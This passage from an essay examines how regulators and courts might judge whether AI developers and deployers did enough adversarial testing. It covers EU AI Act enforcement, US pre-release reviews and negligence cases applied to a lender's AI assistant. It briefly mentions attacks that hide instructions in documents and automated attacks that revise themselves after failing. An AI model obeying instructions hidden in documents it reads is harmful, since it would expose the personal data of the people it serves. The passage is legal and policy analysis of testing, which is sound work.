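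Formal proceedings could open in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission's spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. So there is no finding yet on what counts as adequate testing. The first decision may not supply one, because both incidents raise the question of whether the companies contained their models safely during tests, which is separate from how thoroughly they tested them.

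Whether the AI Act covers these incidents at all is also disputed, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treated the dispute as the first test of the law's limits. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Some lawyers told reporters that this puts testing outside the Commission's authority. If they were right about all testing, much of Article 55 would be pointless, because Recital 114 expects developers to test before release. A more plausible reading is that the Commission can't regulate experiments on a model that never goes on sale, but can examine the earlier tests of a model that does. It is less clear whether the Commission can also punish developers for harm that a model caused during those tests.

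The AI Office has few people for this work. Stan counted 36 in the unit that evaluates models. Pisonero Hernández, writing for Agence Europe before the powers took effect, reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The two counts may use different definitions. A threat-led test of a large European bank needs at least three testers for 12 weeks. If ten of the 36 did nothing but attack models, they could run three tests of that size at a time, or about 12 a year. The Code's safety chapter probably covers 5 to 15 companies, so the unit could perhaps test one model from each company every year, though some of those companies release several.

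The Commission will therefore have to rely mostly on what developers tell it. Uuk describes an open letter in which several non-profits, two members of the European Parliament and a number of researchers made this point. They urged the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims, including evaluation results, and to use all its powers, up to fines and removal from the market. Virkkunen urged companies in October to release new models only after successful safety tests, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Judging whether a test was successful requires a pass mark, which the Act leaves developers to set.

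### A proposal to disclose when testing stopped

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that more access alone won't solve this problem, because developers make judgements, such as when to stop testing, that look like technical facts in their reports. She proposes that the AI Office maintain a public list of the points in a model's life where developers can't avoid such judgements. Developers would have to state what they decided at each point and why, but could still decide as they liked.

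One of her examples comes from OpenAI's safety report for GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a task in a test of dangerous capabilities, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, as if the model had the ability. That choice is cautious there, but would be strange in a test of safeguards, where a refusal usually means the attack failed. A reader who compared two developers' scores without knowing how each counted refusals could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

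Applying the proposal to adversarial testing would take little work. A developer could write in one paragraph that its red team stopped after 20 days because the budget ran out, although it had found a new kind of weakness on day 19. The AI Office could then compare developers and question those that stopped unusually early. However, companies would soon learn which explanations avoid further questions. Regulators also couldn't tell from disclosure alone whether a common practice is good enough, since every developer might stop too soon. Still, they can't easily judge whether a red team stopped too early without knowing why it stopped, and the Code does not expressly require developers to say.

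### Government tests before release in the United States

The American government now intervenes before the release of at least some models. An executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" that gives the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before they come out. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. It reports that on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, and that OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's description seems fair, since a company that has seen a rival lose its best products for almost three weeks is unlikely to regard cooperation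 as optional.

The US government has not published its criteria. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026) that officials were still declining to release information about the framework early that month. Developers in the United States therefore can't read how the government will run an evaluation or what result they have to reach. In Europe, they can read exactly how the Commission will run one, but not the result it requires.

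The American approach has an advantage in timing because a test before release can prevent harm, whereas the Commission will usually act after a model is on the market, apart from its power to take urgent measures. The US government also has a reasonable case for keeping its test questions secret, but it could describe the harms it tests for, the attackers it has in mind and the kind of result that leads to a delay without revealing the questions. Without that information, a developer can't tell how much testing to do in advance, and outsiders can't tell whether the government treats competitors equally.

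A court might not settle the matter either. Congress exempted most agency decisions under the main export control statute from the usual judicial review, so a developer would struggle to get a judge to examine whether a test was fair.

### When a whole industry does too little

In March 1928, two coal barges sank in a gale off New Jersey. The tugs towing them, including the *T.J. Hooper*, had no working radio receivers, so their captains missed storm warnings that other tugs received. Most operators didn't supply radios, but Judge Learned Hand, writing for a federal appeals court in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), held the tugs' owners liable. He accepted that reasonable care is usually what careful people in a trade commonly do. But he wrote that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", and that courts must ultimately decide what care is required.

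The same reasoning would apply if every consumer lender sent its AI assistant 1,000 public prompts overnight and called that red teaming. The custom would be evidence in favour of a lender that followed it, but not a complete defence. A claimant could point out that software that revises failed attacks would have cost the lender a few hundred euros and has beaten defences that withstood fixed attacks.

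The case gives less guidance on expensive tests. Hand stressed that a suitable radio was cheap and fairly reliable. Nobody can say with the same confidence what another month of expert red teaming would find, and a judge might hesitate to fault an entire industry for not buying it.

### The cost formula

Hand suggested a way to weigh expensive precautions in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York harbour during the war after a tug's crew adjusted its mooring lines. It drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in it, and sank with its cargo of flour. The barge's attendant had been ashore for about 21 hours and could probably have got help in time to save it. The court had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly to blame for leaving it unattended. Hand wrote that this depended on the burden of the precaution (B), the probability of an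 accident (P) and the size of the loss (L). Failing to take the precaution is negligent if:

B < P × L

Hand concluded that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours, and the court reduced the owner's damages. He put no numbers into the formula.

Suppose the lender wants its assistant to open past applicants' files so that it can compare payslips from the same employer. Before granting that access, the lender could spend €30,000 on 25 more tester-days at €1,200 each. If the files leaked, the people in them would lose about €400,000 in total. Testing reduces the chance of a leak without removing it, so P here is the size of the reduction. If testing cut the chance from 15% to 5%, for example, P would be ten percentage points.

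| Cut in the chance of a leak | Expected loss avoided | Is €30,000 of testing owed? |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | €40,000 | Yes |
| 7.5 points | €30,000 | No, but only just |
| 5 points | €20,000 | No |

The €400,000 is the loss to applicants, and the lender's managers might decide differently if they counted only their own costs. If they expected to pay €100,000 in compensation, even a ten-point cut would save the lender just €10,000, and they would skip the test. Negligence law is meant to correct this by making companies count other people's losses.

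The formula also requires the lender to consider cheaper precautions. Suppose it could hide the names and bank details in the old payslips for €5,000, cutting the chance of a leak by eight percentage points. That would be worth €32,000, so the lender should hide them. If extra testing would then cut the remaining chance by only two points, it would be worth €8,000, and the lender would no longer have to do the testing.

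### Why nobody knows the probability

The lender knows the cost of extra testing from an invoice and can make a decent estimate of the loss from a leak. The probability that testing would prevent a leak is much harder to estimate because it combines several guesses. Testing prevents a leak only if the system has a weakness that earlier tests missed, the testers find it and the lender fixes it, and an attacker would otherwise have used it. If the lender puts these three chances at 40%, 60% and 40%, testing cuts the chance of a leak by 9.6 percentage points, and the lender has a duty to do it. If the last figure is 20%, which no one could prove is a worse guess than 40%, the cut is 4.8 points and the lender has no such duty.

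The lender's own results help only a little, because its 600 failed attacks are consistent with a wide range of success rates. Past frauds are a poor guide too, because the model and the attackers' tools keep changing. Hand acknowledged the general problem in *Moisan v. Loftus* (1949), writing that, of the three quantities, only the burden of taking care could ever be estimated in numbers, and often not even that.

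People who judge a risk after the harm has happened also tend to overestimate it. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, asked people whether a city should take precautions against a flood. Three quarters of those asked before any flood thought one too unlikely to justify the cost. Most of those given the same evidence after a flood found the city negligent for having done nothing. Warning people about this bias made no significant difference.

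The lender should therefore write down its three guesses, and its reasons, before it decides how much testing to buy. A judge could still reject them, but would see what the lender knew at the time. A lender that has never tested its assistant can't safely argue that it had no reason to expect a leak. Courts generally ask what a reasonable company would have known, and attacks that hide instructions in documents appear in OWASP's free guide and in a draft European standard.

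### Fair notice and vague orders

Companies sometimes argue that it is unfair to punish them for breaking a duty that nobody had spelled out. The hotel company Wyndham made that argument when the FTC sued it over three breaches in 2008 and 2009, in which hackers stole card data belonging to more than 619,000 customers. The FTC relied on a statute that bans unfair business practices but does not mention cybersecurity, and Wyndham said it had never received fair notice of the security measures the FTC required.

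In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), a federal appeals court rejected this defence. It held that Wyndham was entitled only to fair notice that its conduct could break the statute, not to advance notice of the specific measures the FTC wanted. Under the statute, companies must weigh the likely harm to consumers against the cost of preventing it. The judges admitted that some cases would be close, but did not think this one was. According to the FTC, Wyndham had used no firewall at critical points, had stored some card data in readable text, and had been hacked twice before the third breach.

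The ruling let the lawsuit continue without deciding whether Wyndham's security was unfair. The two sides settled later that year, and Wyndham agreed to yearly audits of its card-data security under the card industry's own standard, which supplied the detail that the statute lacked.

*Wyndham* is unfavorable to a company that has run no adversarial test at all. A company that ran a 20-day test when the regulator would have preferred 30 days has a much better argument, because the judges had that kind of close case in mind.

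A regulator's order can be too vague to enforce if it requires only "reasonable" measures. An employee of LabMD, a small medical laboratory in Georgia, installed a file-sharing program on a work computer and exposed a file with personal data on about 9,300 patients. The FTC ordered LabMD to set up a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect such data. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), a federal appeals court assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's carelessness had been unfair, but threw out the order because it was too vague to enforce. The judges imagined a later hearing at which the FTC's expert testified that a reasonable programme needed a certain feature and LabMD's expert testified that it didn't. A court could not punish LabMD for breaking the order, because the order did not settle which expert was right.

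An order that told the lender to "conduct adequate adversarial testing" would have the same defect. The FTC could instead order it to hire independent testers every year, give them full information about the system, and have them attack every route by which documents enter and repeat the attacks after repairs. An expert could check each of those requirements. After the FTC lost the case, Smith (2020), then head of its consumer protection bureau, announced in *New and improved FTC data security orders* that the agency's orders had become more specific, with requirements such as staff training, encryption and systems to monitor for security incidents.

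In the two data security cases, judges accepted a vague duty in a statute but not in an order against a particular company. A regulator can therefore put off defining adequate testing only until it writes an order. None of the four rulings binds a court in Colorado, which is in a different federal circuit, though a judge there could find them persuasive.

### How far this reasoning applies in Europe

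A European developer can't use the cost formula to excuse skipping required tests, even if they would have cost more than the harm they prevented. American negligence claims usually require someone to have suffered a loss, while the Commission can fine a developer that skipped the adversarial testing required by Article 55 even if its model never hurt anyone. Costs are more likely to matter when the developer did test and the dispute is over how much more it should have done, because EU law requires the Commission to act proportionately.

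The word "negligently" also appears in Article 101 of the AI Act, which allows fines for intentional or negligent breaches, but it probably means something different there. In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), a case about data protection fines, the EU's Court of Justice held that a company can be fined if it could not have been unaware that its conduct broke the rules, whether or not it knew. That test concerns what the company should have realised about the law, and doesn't compare the cost of a precaution with the loss it could prevent. If the court reads the AI Act the same way, a developer that ignored the Code's advice on testing and had no plan of its own would find it hard to plead ignorance.

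European data protection law comes closer to Hand's reasoning, and it already applies to the lender because payslips contain personal data. Article 32 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires "appropriate" security given the state of the art, the cost, and the likelihood and severity of the risks, and mentions a process for regularly testing security measures. The Court of Justice interpreted this article in *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), after hackers had taken data on millions of people from Bulgaria's tax agency. It held that a successful attack does not by itself prove that the security was inadequate. But the organisation must prove that its measures were appropriate, and a national court must examine them in substance. An expert's report is not always needed to prove this and may not be enough.

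Who bears the burden of proof could matter more than any formula. In an American negligence case, the applicant normally has to show that the lender tested too little. Under the GDPR, the lender has to show that its security was good enough, which will be hard with only a certificate and a 99% pass rate.

The AI Act's high-risk rules may eventually require more than the cost formula does. Article 9 requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design "as far as technically feasible", and any remaining risk must be acceptable. If a repair is feasible but costs slightly more than the expected loss, the lender could skip it under Hand's formula. Article 9 might still require it, though a court could use proportionality to rule out extreme expense.

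Irish courts do resemble American ones when an individual sues for negligence. They consider the probability and seriousness of the harm and the cost of preventing it, without putting them into a formula. In *Dunne v National Maternity Hospital* (1989), the Irish Supreme Court also took a position similar to the one in *The T.J. Hooper*. It held that doctors can be negligent even when they follow general and approved practice, if the practice has inherent defects that should be obvious to anyone who thinks about it. An applicant whose payslip leaked could make the same argument against a lender that relied on the industry's usual overnight test.
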